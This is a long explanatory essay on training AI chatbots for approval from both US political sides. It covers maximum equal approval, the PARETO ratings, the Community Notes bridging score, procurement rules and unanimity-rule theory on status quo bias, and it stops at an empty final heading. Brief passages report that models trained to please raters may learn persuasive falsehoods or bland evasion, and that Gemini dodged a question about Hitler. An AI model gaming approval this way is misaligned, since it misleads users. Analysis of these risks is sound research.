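# Status quo bias and the moving political center when AI models are trained for approval from both parties

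## What a cross-partisan target is, and three claims against it

People ask AI chatbots many political questions, and the companies that build them need a way to tell whether the answers are fair. One way is to ask people on opposing political sides whether they approve of an answer. For example, the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked 24 language models from eight companies whether the United States should abolish the death penalty or keep it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two of the answers. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba favoured abolition because execution leaves no second chance, and its answer left out victims' families and deterrence. American raters saw it as left-leaning. A Google model gave a neutral answer, with strong arguments for both sides and a closing note that there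 is no widespread consensus and the states remain divided. Raters found neutral answers of this kind less biased and of higher quality.

If answers are judged by approval from both sides, the Google answer wins, and nobody has to decide whether the death penalty is right. A supporter and an opponent of the death penalty can both find the answer acceptable and still disagree. But its last sentence describes American opinion at the time. If that opinion changed, the sentence would become false, and raters might accept an answer they now mark down as one-sided. The objection to this way of judging answers starts from its dependence on current opinion.

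A cross-partisan target is a training or evaluation goal that rewards an answer when people on opposing political sides both approve of it. Raters approve of an answer when they judge that it is acceptable or fairly includes their view, even if they don't agree with it. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most fully developed version in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*. They call an answer neutral when it reaches "maximum equal approval", the highest approval that both sides can give equally. They recruited 7,434 people in the United States, asked each where they stood on four of 20 disputed issues, and had them rate AI answers without telling them which model had written each one.

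Such a group is a panel, meaning the people whose ratings a researcher collects at a stated date. The sides need not be parties. Stray and colleagues divided their panel by position on each issue, and found that opinion on some issues, such as the death penalty, lines up poorly with the split between liberals and conservatives. Their panel was American, as are most panels and polls in this field, so it is unclear how far the results carry over to countries with several parties.

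In training from human feedback, people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. A cross-partisan version would give a high reward only when predicted approval is high in both parties. The reward model keeps predicting the judgments of the panel it learned from, however old they are, until developers train it on new ones.

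The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable to hold in public at a given time. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain why politicians back only some of the policies open to them. They can lose office for backing a policy outside the range that voters accept. Colleagues named the window after Overton after he died in 2003. AI researchers have since used the idea to build a measure called the OvertonScore, which is the share of the perspectives inside the window that an answer includes. Stray and colleagues compare it with their own measure.

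Status quo bias is a tendency to favour what exists or is accepted now only because it is current. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it appeared as the current arrangement. Someone who keeps an old law because changing it would cost too much has a separate reason, and so is not biased in this sense. "Status quo" can mean either the policy in force or the opinion now accepted. Approval from both parties depends on current opinion, so training for it does not favour a law that voters in both parties have come to dislike.

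### Questions of fact, of value, and mixed questions

Whether the climate is changing is a question of fact, which evidence settles regardless of who approves of the answer. Whether any murderer deserves to die is a question of value. Whether the United States should tax carbon is a mixed question, because the answer depends on how far a tax would cut emissions and at what cost, and on how much weight to give to people not yet born. The death penalty is also a mixed question when the debate includes whether it deters crime. Stray and colleagues class the carbon tax as a values question and limited their study to such questions, though they grant that most real controversies mix facts and values.

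The objection is strongest on questions of fact. If many voters on one side reject a true finding, an answer written to win their approval will tend to be wrong or evasive, and later evidence can show this. No such evidence will emerge on a pure question of value. A moral view can be vindicated only in the weaker sense that people later come to accept it widely on reflection, and a sceptic may deny that this is vindication at all. Most questions mix fact and value, and these are probably the hardest to police, because an answer that gives each side a respectful paragraph can make a settled factual point look open.

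Stray and colleagues hope that their target will favour the truth, because raters object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to later work. Hall is more cautious. He told Harrison that what users see as neutral may not be correct, and that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh how slanted an answer seems.

Some questions of value are also settled, in that nearly everyone gives the same answer. Hall, in *AI's Political Architecture*, recalls that in February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini who had harmed society more, Elon Musk by tweeting memes or Hitler, and Gemini replied that each individual should decide. A panel of Republicans and Democrats would presumably have marked Gemini down for that reply, which counts in favour of asking people rather than applying a fixed rule that every question gets two sides.

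### Why anyone wants such a target

The main reason to seek approval from both parties is trust. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, cite a March 2026 poll in which 46 percent of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. Stray and colleagues take their argument from the study of mediation, where a neutral party is useful because both sides accept it as legitimate. They would rather have an information source that everyone trusts than rival sources that each serve one camp. They want enough widely used AI models to be neutral, but don't want every model to be.

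Balanced answers seem to lose only a little approval. In their data, the loss averaged less than 10 percent compared with answers that took the rater's own side. Hall, Westwood and Grimmer found something similar using a different method. In their study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher marks for quality to answers that raters had scored as unslanted. The study also found a problem to fix, since raters from both parties saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

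President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and bars developers from intentionally building in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The only dogma it names is diversity, equity and inclusion. The order contains no test of neutrality and doesn't mention approval from both parties. It created demand for a neutrality test, and a cross-partisan target is one candidate.

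Carrying out the order has taken more than a year, and the wording has shifted on the way:

- In December 2025 the White House budget director, Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their policies so that contracts for language models would cover both principles. Agencies may also ask vendors for the results of bias tests, for instance tests with paired political prompts. The memo lapses after two years unless the director decides otherwise.
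- Department of Energy (2026) guidance from May applied the memo to that department's purchases.
- The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, first proposed that contractors make "commercial efforts" to comply. Its June 2026 draft removed that qualifier, as the law firm's note, Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, points out.
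- The GSA then retreated. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, the clause effective October 19, 2026 mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", along with the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" toward factual and objective answers, and the government may test models for "unsolicited ideological content".
- A Pentagon memo dated one day later went the other way. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that it supplies contract templates built on the original two principles and treats compliance with them as mandatory.

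So two of the largest federal buyers now work from different wordings. Outside procurement, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement in July 2026 (PYMNTS, *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

The companies state their aims in similar language, and Metaxa and Engler collect several of these statements. Anthropic seeks "political even-handedness" and has published the automated test it uses. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias in any direction, and pursues this mainly through objectivity. Meta wants its Llama models to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. Google at first restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India, and has more recently moved to giving both sides.

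OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version that encouraged thoughtful answers on politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 29, 2026), the company reorganised the document around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimization.

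These aims are similar to a cross-partisan target, but they describe properties of the text, such as balance or objectivity, while a cross-partisan target depends on how people react to the text. Stray and colleagues note that the companies' published bias tests do not use human raters, and Hall objects that Anthropic and OpenAI let their own models judge what counts as biased. When he and his coauthors compared such automated grades with the views of Americans, the two often differed. Criticism of the cross-partisan target therefore applies only partly to the companies' current practice, though it would apply fully if they took Hall's advice and let the public do the grading.

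### Anchoring, penalty and drift

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that neutrality is unattainable in both theory and practice, and looks for ways to approximate it. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* agrees, and adds that even moderate positions are political perspectives. The objection considered here is narrower. It assumes that a developer can hit the target and concerns what happens when one does.

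Hall has raised this objection, although he favours measuring what users perceive. Harrison, in his account of Hall's work, writes that models that veer toward neutrality could inadvertently reinforce the status quo, which is itself a kind of slant. He reports Hall's comment that there is "no clean solution". In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall himself writes that "neutrality prioritizes the status quo" and may suppress new ideas that challenge prevailing norms. The passage is about twentieth-century broadcasting, when American stations had to present contrasting views on controversial issues. Stray and colleagues raise a related criticism of their own position, taken from the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, that treating two groups as formally equal when one oppresses the other reproduces the existing order.

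Three separate claims are folded together in these remarks, and each needs its own evidence.

Anchoring is the claim that the target ties a model's answers to present opinion. The standard becomes whatever a panel accepts on the day it rates the answers, and the model cannot distinguish views people hold for good reasons from views they hold out of habit. Some tie follows from the target's definition, so the dispute is over how tight it is and whether it does harm. A critic has to show that a better standard was available and would have produced a different answer.

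The penalty claim is that minority positions, meaning views held by a small share of the population, are penalized even when they are right. The researcher may not count them as a side, and an answer that takes them seriously may lose the approval of both sides that are counted. Stray and colleagues reply that equal approval protects the weak, since the smaller side counts for as much as the larger. That is true of a minority of 30 percent facing a majority of 70, but equal approval does little for a view that 3 percent hold.

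The method Stray and colleagues suggest for choosing sides shows this, because a position needs enough supporters to be included, however plausible it is. If an answer has room for *k* sides, the method guarantees a place to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. With four sides, the threshold is 25 percent. A view with 3 percent support would be guaranteed a place only in an answer with at least 34 sides, and they reasonably point out that nobody wants to read an answer that long.

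Drift is a change over time in a model's answers to the same question. Critics who make this claim expect answers to move when the parties do, even without new evidence or arguments. Some evidence suggests that answers shift with events. Metaxa and Engler, who query models every week, found that GPT-5 refused more questions on abortion while the Texas legislature was debating abortion medication in 2025, then returned to normal a week later. They stress that this does not establish a cause. The Brookings researchers, however, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that the mainstream ones, except Grok, had not changed much in response to the new politics in Washington. Neither study tests the claim directly, because neither singled out models trained on approval from both sides.

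Reducing anchoring also increases drift, because new ratings keep a model's answers from going out of date but make them follow the parties. Hall hopes that companies will survey users periodically and adjust their models as political norms change, which would keep the answers current through the same process that worries critics of drift. Whether the movement is a fault depends on why opinion moved. A model should follow voters who learned something, but there is much less reason for it to follow voters who went along when their party's leaders switched positions.

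## How approval from both sides becomes a score

The way a developer turns approval into a number affects how closely a model's answers follow present opinion. Researchers have described two methods in enough detail to work through by hand. In the first, surveyors ask people their position on an issue and whether they approve of an answer, then look for the answer that does best with both sides at once. The second comes from the fact-checking notes on X, where raters don't state their positions and an algorithm infers the sides from past ratings.

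### Maximum equal approval

In February 2025, Stray set out the first method in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*. Surveyors would ask people on each side whether an answer fairly represents their view alongside other views. Stray borrowed the idea from Wikipedia, whose editors aim for articles that all the main parties to a dispute can accept as accurately describing their views.

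As an illustration, Stray asked a small Llama model whether the war in Gaza was a genocide, and kept three of its answers. One concluded that the war was not a clear example of genocide, another that it may be one, and the third gave arguments for each view without choosing. Stray expected the third to score highest but did not survey anyone, and guessed that even the best possible answer might get only 20 percent approval from each side. So the highest equal approval on a very divisive question could still be low.

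Stray and colleagues turned the idea into a formula in May 2026. Write *s*₁ for the approval that an answer gets from one side and *s*₂ for its approval from the other. The choice then takes two steps:

1. Drop every answer that some other answer beats, meaning that the other one does at least as well with both sides and better with one of them. The answers left over form the Pareto frontier, a term from economics for the options where one side can gain only if the other loses.
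2. Among those, choose the answer with the smallest gap between *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Without the first step, an answer that both sides hated equally would count as perfectly neutral.

If small changes of wording can slightly raise or lower either side's approval, the frontier has no breaks. Its two ends favour opposite sides, so *s*₁ equals *s*₂ somewhere in between. This happens at only one point, the point of maximum equal approval, because along the frontier any gain in one side's approval lowers the other's. Stray and colleagues also considered other measures of imbalance, such as the ratio of the two scores, or taking the answer whose lower score is highest. On a complete frontier, all of these lead to the same point. In practice, researchers can compare only the answers that people have rated, so the measures could lead to different choices, though in the 2026 data they mostly led to the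 same one.

### What an American panel approved of

The 20 issues in that data set, called PARETO, include abortion, gun control and school vouchers. For each issue, the researchers chose one poll question with two opposing positions and ten questions that a user might ask a chatbot. They adapted nearly all of the user questions from Reddit posts, and the wording ranged from strongly for the policy to strongly against it.

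Each of the 200 questions got eight answers, for a total of 1,600. Five of the eight were default answers from GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three: one arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one that gave each side a paragraph of equal length and ended with the trade-offs without choosing a side.

Participants read one answer on each of their four issues and rated how much they agreed with seven statements about it, which produced 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", with strong disagreement counted as 0, "neither agree nor disagree" as 0.5, and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.68 is therefore an average strength of approval, not the percentage of people who approved.

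The statement also differs slightly from the one in the 2025 proposal, which asked whether the answer fairly includes the rater's view. The researchers asked about that too, as well as about fairness, bias and how well the answer summarised the issue. The replies to all five rose and fell together, but by different amounts. When participants moved from an answer on their own side to a balanced one, their agreement that the answer "is fair" fell by 2 percent at most, while their approval fell by several times as much. A developer who trained on the fairness question would therefore see almost no drop in scores for balanced answers.

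The table shows average approval over all 20 issues. The "conservative side" means people who took the more conservative position on a given issue, whatever they call themselves. The last column shows the number of issues on which each kind of answer was the point of maximum equal approval.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 2 |
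| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 3 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 3 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0 |
| GPT, conservative stance | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0 |
| GPT, liberal stance | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0 |
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 12 |

Suppose these averages belonged to a single question. The conservative-stance answer stays on the frontier because no other answer reaches 0.74 with conservatives, and the liberal-stance answer stays because no other reaches 0.75 with liberals. Grok's default answer has a gap of only 0.01, but it drops off because the balanced answer scores 0.08 higher with both sides. Claude's default answer eliminates those of Gemini and Llama. That leaves five answers, with gaps of 0.26 for the conservative stance, 0.28 for the liberal stance, 0.12 for GPT's default, 0.06 for Claude's and 0.01 for the balanced answer, which wins because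 its gap is the smallest. The balanced answer also wins if the rule is to take the highest lower score, since its lower score is 0.68, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for the one-sided answers.

The researchers made this choice separately for each issue, and the results were less uniform at that level. A model's default answer won on eight of the 20 issues. The loss of approval for balanced answers also varied. On abortion, people on the conservative side gave the balanced answer 26 percent less approval than the one that argued their case, and on police funding the liberal side gave it 14 percent less. Stray and colleagues attributed such drops to disapproval of including the other side at all. One participant wrote of school vouchers that there were no other perspectives to consider. Approval therefore partly measures how willing people are to see their opponents' case included, and that willingness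 could change even if the number of people holding each view stayed the same.

All of these numbers come from a single round of the survey, which each person could take once. The participants were volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers aimed for 45 percent conservatives, 15 percent moderates and 40 percent liberals, and raised the payment from $2.25 to $3.00 when conservatives were slow to sign up. The study is good evidence that answers with broad approval existed for these people at that time, but a single survey can't show whether the same answers would win approval two years later.

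### The bridging score behind Community Notes

On X, users who join a programme called Community Notes can attach a short correction or explanation to a misleading post. Other contributors rate the note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone if its ratings are good enough. On February 28, 2022, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), the platform replaced simple majority rule with a bridging algorithm, which favours notes supported by people who usually disagree.

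The algorithm treats each rating as a number (1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful, 0 for not helpful) and predicts it with this sum:

rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The overall mean measures how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept measures how much more or less generous one rater is. The two factors place raters and notes on a single line. Their product raises the predicted rating when the rater and note are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The note's bridging score is its intercept, which captures the helpfulness left over after accounting for generosity and side-taking. Contributors never state a party. The model fits the line that best explains which raters liked which notes, and on X that line roughly matches left and right.

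A computer chooses all these numbers together to minimize the prediction error plus a penalty for large values. The penalty is five times as heavy on intercepts as on factors (0.15 against 0.03), so when the ratings could mean either that a note is good or that one side likes it, the fit tends toward the second explanation.

Suppose earlier ratings have put the raters on side A at +1 and those on side B at −1, and the usual rating from all of them is 0.3. Two notes each get 36 "helpful" ratings and four "not helpful" ratings.

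| | Helpful ratings, side A | Helpful ratings, side B | Note intercept | Note factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| Second note | 36 of 36 | 0 of 4 | 0.15 | 0.51 |

A majority rule would publish both notes, since 90 percent of raters found each one helpful. The bridging algorithm instead gives each side equal weight and averages the two. Both sides rated the first note 0.9, so without the penalties its intercept would be 0.9 minus the usual 0.3, or 0.6. The second note's ratings of 1 and 0 average to 0.5, so its intercept would be 0.2.

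The penalties then pull both scores toward zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty on the intercept works like starting every note with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. With that included, the scores are 0.49 and 0.15. This is a simplification, because the real algorithm estimates the raters' numbers at the same time. To pass, a note currently needs an intercept of at least 0.40 and a factor between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet some further checks. The first note passes, and the second fails on both its intercept and its factor.

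A 37th helpful rating from side A would change the second note's score by less than a thousandth, while one helpful rating from side B would raise it from 0.15 to 0.22. Laprevotte points out that an extra helpful rating from the side that already likes a note can even lower its score.

A note also needs enough ratings to reach the 0.40 threshold. With the same level of support, the first note would have failed with ten ratings and passed with about 18. Notes that fall short usually wait for more ratings, but those with an intercept below −0.05 are marked not helpful (*Auditing the Auditors*, 2026). In November 2025, X added a second scoring model that can publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the main scorer, only 59 percent of the notes X had published met both of the main scorer's conditions, so the 0.40 rule no longer fully describes which notes are published. Even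 with the second model, X published only about 11 percent of the 857,256 notes that people and bots wrote between November 10, 2025 and August 30, 2026.

X re-estimates the whole model every hour, so a published note can later disappear. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2 percent later disappeared. Once a note was public, it received many more ratings, in effect from a different and more divided panel. Support rose among contributors who shared the note writer's outlook and fell among those with the opposite outlook. Notes on political and health topics were among the most likely to disappear.

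According to Laprevotte, X permanently locks a note's status two weeks after someone creates it. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) describes the lock as coming after two weeks without any changes. The paper studied notes that an AI model keeps rewriting, which may explain the difference.

### From a score to a training reward

So far, people have rated finished texts, but training a language model requires a score for every draft it produces, far more than any panel could read. In June 2025, Li, De and colleagues, several of whom work on Community Notes at X, proposed a way around this in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, which they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model learns from past ratings to predict how different types of contributor would rate a new note. The system then computes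 the note intercept that those predicted ratings would produce and uses it as the reward. Training pushes the language model toward drafts with higher predicted intercepts.

If the two notes in the example were drafts, and the reward model predicted their ratings correctly, the first would score 0.49 and the second 0.15. A reward that only counted predicted helpful ratings would give them the same score.

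Li and colleagues are frank about what could go wrong. A model that learns to please raters may write notes that are persuasive and false. It may also settle into a bland style whose main merit is that it offends nobody. They suggest paying the model something extra for trying new styles and framings, though that would add variety of expression and wouldn't necessarily let in an unpopular view. (*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* uses the same name for something else, training a model on which papers other scientists cite. That paper, published in 2026, has nothing to do with political sides.)

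Maximum equal approval can become a reward in much the same way. In 2025, Stray proposed tuning with a model that predicts what each side would say. The gap between the sides isn't a good enough reward by itself, since a model could close it by annoying everyone. The lower of the two predicted scores works better. Using the averages in the PARETO table, this reward would be 0.68 for the balanced answer, 0.64 for Claude's default and 0.48 for the conservative stance.

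An ordinary reward that averaged the two sides equally would also put the balanced answer first, at 0.685, so on these numbers a two-sided reward changes the top answer only when the panel is lopsided. If four-fifths of the raters came from the liberal side, the plain average would put GPT's default answer ahead of the balanced one, by 0.696 to 0.688. The two-sided reward would still favor the balanced answer, because the lower of the two sides' scores would not change.

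Community Notes is a live system on X and determines what readers see. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Meta's version is open to contributors in the United States, and tests are starting in 16 Latin American countries. AI already writes notes for the system on X, though people still do all the rating. Outside developers have been able to connect note-writing bots since 2025, and in February 2026 X introduced Collaborative Notes, which its own model, Grok, drafts and then revises in response to contributors' ratings and suggestions. By May 5, 2026, there were 19,146 versions of such notes. As De and colleagues describe the process, human feedback goes into the next draft of a note, which is not the same as retraining Grok.

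PARETO only evaluates finished models, and using either score as a training reward remains a proposal. Developers do train models for political balance, but by other means. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method in which an AI judge rates each answer from 1 (left-leaning) to 5 (right-leaning). Answers rated 3 get the highest reward, and unhelpful answers get none, however balanced. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic also trains Claude for even-handedness. Neither method uses approval ratings from a panel drawn from both sides.

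### Where the date enters

Maximum equal approval is tied to a particular time even before anyone rates an answer. Stray and colleagues picked issues on which Americans are divided now, and took the two sides of each from existing poll questions. Their wording on affirmative action matches a question that pollsters asked between 1995 and 2000, and their question on police funding matches one from 2020. Participants then reported their positions and approved or disapproved of answers by the standards they held on the day of the survey. The frontier also depends on when the study was done, because it contains only answers from early 2026 models. A better answer written later could change the winner even if no one's opinion had changed.

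The number of people on each side does not directly affect the score, because *s*₁ and *s*₂ are averages within a side. If a tenth of the people who oppose a carbon tax began to support it, *s*₁ and *s*₂ would both stay the same unless the converts rated answers differently from the people they left or the people they joined. A critic who wants to show that the target follows opinion therefore needs evidence about what each side will accept, not just a poll showing that support for a policy has risen.

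In Community Notes, the ratings, the raters' usual generosity and their positions on the line can all change with each update. A note's score could in principle shift without any new ratings, because its raters had moved on the line. The lock then freezes the result, so a note from 2023 keeps the status its raters gave it that year. A developer who trained a model on the archive would be mixing verdicts from several years.

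With a reward model, it also matters when its training data ended and when the developer last used it to adjust the language model. On X, a new note that loses one side's support can disappear at the next hourly update, but a language model trained on the same ratings will keep writing such notes until someone retrains it.

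## Why two-sided approval favours what is already accepted

Retraining a model on fresh ratings would stop it falling behind public opinion. A critic can still object that requiring approval from both sides favours existing arrangements. Political theorists have argued for decades over a similar requirement, the unanimity rule, under which a group can change a policy only if every member agrees.

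### When everyone must agree

The best-known defence of the rule comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock, in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). They start from external costs, which are costs that people's choices impose on others. A majority imposes such costs whenever it outvotes someone. In the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, they imagine many owners drilling into one pool of oil. All might gain from some limit on drilling, but an owner with more modern equipment could lose from the limit the majority picked, and only a veto would protect that owner completely.

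Unanimous agreement takes time and bargaining, so Buchanan and Tullock accept that rational people will choose majority rule for many decisions as a practical compromise, though unanimity remains their ideal. They also don't expect vetoes to block every worthwhile change, because the winners can compensate the losers. If smoke from a factory damages nearby houses, the homeowners can pay a tax that subsidises cleaner equipment, and the factory's owners will agree to install it. If no such payment could satisfy everyone, Buchanan and Tullock conclude that the external cost was not real.

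When bargaining fails, the existing policy continues, even if few people would choose it today. Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, quote Clark Kerr, a president of the University of California: "The status quo is the only solution that cannot be vetoed." They distinguish two complaints about this rule. The first is that it treats policies unequally. If a change needs two-thirds support and three of five voters want it, the existing policy stays. If every voter's preference were reversed, so that only two wanted the change, the existing policy would still stay. The second is that it treats people unequally, since those who happen to like the present arrangement can impose it on everyone else.

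The philosopher Brian Barry added that people can use a veto to attack as well as to defend. A member who has no objection to a project can threaten to block it unless the others pay, and some worthwhile projects will fail as a result. Compensation, which Buchanan and Tullock offer as the remedy, gives people a reason to make such threats.

Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that it is logically impossible to give everybody a right of consent, because doing nothing is also a policy. If one citizen wants to keep a law and another wants to repeal it, one of them will live under a decision they rejected. Rae's example is a rich person who may keep a twenty-seventh fur coat by refusing to part with it, while someone else's sick child goes hungry. In earlier work, he showed that majority rule does best if getting an unwanted policy is as bad as missing a wanted one. Unanimity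 looks safest only to someone who thinks getting an unwanted change is much worse than missing a wanted one.

### The line between −1 and +1

The political scientist George Tsebelis used this idea to compare governments. A veto player is a person or body that must agree to a change, such as the US president or each party in a coalition government. *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis, 2000) measures how easily a government can change policy by the size of the set of policies that all its veto players prefer to the current one. This set tends to be smaller when there are more veto players or their preferences are further apart.

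Suppose policies lie on a line, with the left party's favourite at −1 and the right party's at +1, and each party prefers whatever is closer to its own favourite. If the current policy is at 0.3, the left accepts only moves to the left and the right accepts only moves to the right, so no move satisfies both. The same is true of every starting point from −1 to +1, even 0.9, which the left dislikes intensely.

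A policy outside that range can move. If the policy is at 1.5, both parties prefer anything between 0.5 and 1.5 to it. The table shows what happens to this policy as the parties move further apart.

| Parties' favourite points | Starting points that cannot move | Changes from 1.5 that both prefer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 and +0.5 | −0.5 to +0.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1 and +1 | −1 to +1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| −1.25 and +1.25 | −1.25 to +1.25 | 1 to 1.5 |
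| −1.5 and +1.5 | −1.5 to +1.5 | none |

A third party at 0 would make no difference, because it accepts every change that the other two both accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". This model suggests that if AI developers also required approval from moderates, few additional answers would be blocked, but requiring approval from a group more extreme than either side could block many.

Tsebelis uses the theory to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed in the 1990s while smaller changes later passed. He also uses it to explain the European Union's burst of legislation after 1987, when a treaty let governments pass many laws by a qualified majority where custom had required all of them to agree. Europe completed its single market within five years. The governments had signed the treaty because they wanted that market, so the voting rule may have been only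 part of the cause. Tsebelis thinks stability is good or bad depending on whether one likes the current policy.

A veto can even preserve a policy that everyone would like to replace. *A Nonequilibrium Analysis of Unanimity Rule, Majority Rule, and Pareto* (Dougherty and Edward, 2005) studies voting on a line when proposals arrive at random. In its model, majority rule was almost always better than unanimity at reaching policies that nobody could improve on without making someone worse off. The example above helps to show why. With voters at −1, 0 and +1 and a policy at 1.5, a majority accepts any proposal between −1.5 and 1.5, but all three accept only those between 0.5 and 1.5, so a random proposal is much less likely to pass under unanimity.

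### Where an AI system has a default

The argument applies to AI where a rule specifies what happens if the two sides disagree. In Community Notes, the default is to show no note. A correction that one side supports and the other rejects stays hidden, and readers see the post as its author wrote it. Most notes end up hidden, although many fail for lack of ratings rather than because of a dispute. The default protects the post, which may call for radical change or contain a new falsehood, rather than existing law or majority opinion.

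A developer could give a chatbot a default by telling it to refuse, or to give a stock reply about reasonable people disagreeing, whenever no answer was likely to please both sides. How often the chatbot used this default would depend on the approval score the developer required from each side. In the American ratings that Stray and colleagues collected, each of the 20 issues had an answer that scored above 0.60 with both sides, so a threshold of 0.60 would have let the chatbot answer on all of them. But scores rarely rose above 0.70. At that threshold, the chatbot could have answered on easier issues, such as school vouchers and whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but would have used the default on abortion and health care. If the sides became less willing to approve of the same answers, the chatbot would use the default more often, just as Tsebelis's set of acceptable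 changes shrinks when parties move apart.

A model can hedge by default without being instructed to. Training from human feedback usually includes a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, which keeps the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. If the earlier model hedged on a question, a firmer answer must gain enough extra approval to outweigh the penalty. This gives the earlier answer an advantage, though a large enough gain in approval will overcome it.

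### Why maximum equal approval is different

Maximum equal approval, as Stray and colleagues define it, has no default. All the available answers are compared, including a refusal, and none gets credit for being the current one. Stray and colleagues point out that a refusal may show no slant and still win less approval than a good answer would.

Voting theorists call a rule neutral if the result depends only on voters' preferences, not on the options' labels. *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* notes that rules that aren't neutral can have a built-in preference for the status quo. Two-thirds voting was not neutral in the example with five voters, but maximum equal approval is, because if raters swapped the scores they gave to two answers, the answers would swap places.

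Suppose an answer recommends a policy on the line, and each side's approval falls at the same rate as the recommendation moves away from that side's favourite point. If those points are −1 and +1, the two sides are equally satisfied at 0. The rule chooses 0 whether the current law is at −0.8 or 0.8. If the law is at 0.8, an answer at 0 is worse for the right than one that endorses the law, and under a unanimity rule the right would have blocked the move to 0. The unanimity result therefore doesn't apply directly.

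The present distribution of opinion, including how much disagreement each side will tolerate, fixes the answer at 0. If approval on the left fell twice as fast with distance as approval on the right, the chosen point would move from 0 to −1/3, closer to the less tolerant side. Existing law can still affect the result indirectly, because people who favour an arrangement they are used to will rate answers accordingly, and the formula does not correct for this. The model applies best to answers that end in a recommendation, since a balanced answer can also describe both positions without recommending anything between them.

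### Reasons that everyone could accept

Political philosophers have a parallel dispute about public justification, the idea that a state should coerce people only for reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. John Rawls applied a version of this idea mainly to constitutional questions and basic justice, while Gerald Gaus applied it to individual laws. For Gaus, a law is unjustified if some reasonable citizen has good enough reason to prefer no law on the matter, and people then remain free to act as they like. He accepted that this favours a smaller state.

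Critics object that "no law" isn't a fair starting point, partly because property depends on laws that the state enforces. But Gaus's default also differs from the status quo, since his test could strike down a century-old law. Andrew Lister distinguished applying the requirement to laws, where a failure to agree means that the state does nothing, from applying it to reasons. In the second case, citizens set aside the reasons that some of them could not accept and decide using the rest, so inaction has no special advantage. A requirement of general acceptability favours existing arrangements only if they are what people get when agreement fails.

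Buchanan took the status quo as his starting point, and libertarians have disagreed about what that implies. A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) says that it was a starting point for analysis and carried no moral weight. But the economist Murray Rothbard, in a passage quoted in the Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy*, complains that the unanimity rule puts "a stamp of approval on existing government actions".

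Munger and Vanberg defend Buchanan by asking what standard his critics would use instead of agreement. Anyone who says the status quo has too much protection needs some way to judge which changes are legitimate, and Buchanan doubted that any such standard exists apart from agreement. He asked what right scholars had to impose their private values on everyone else. A developer who trains a model for approval from both parties can give the same reply on questions of value, but it is much weaker on questions of fact, which evidence can settle.

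### Equal treatment of unequal sides

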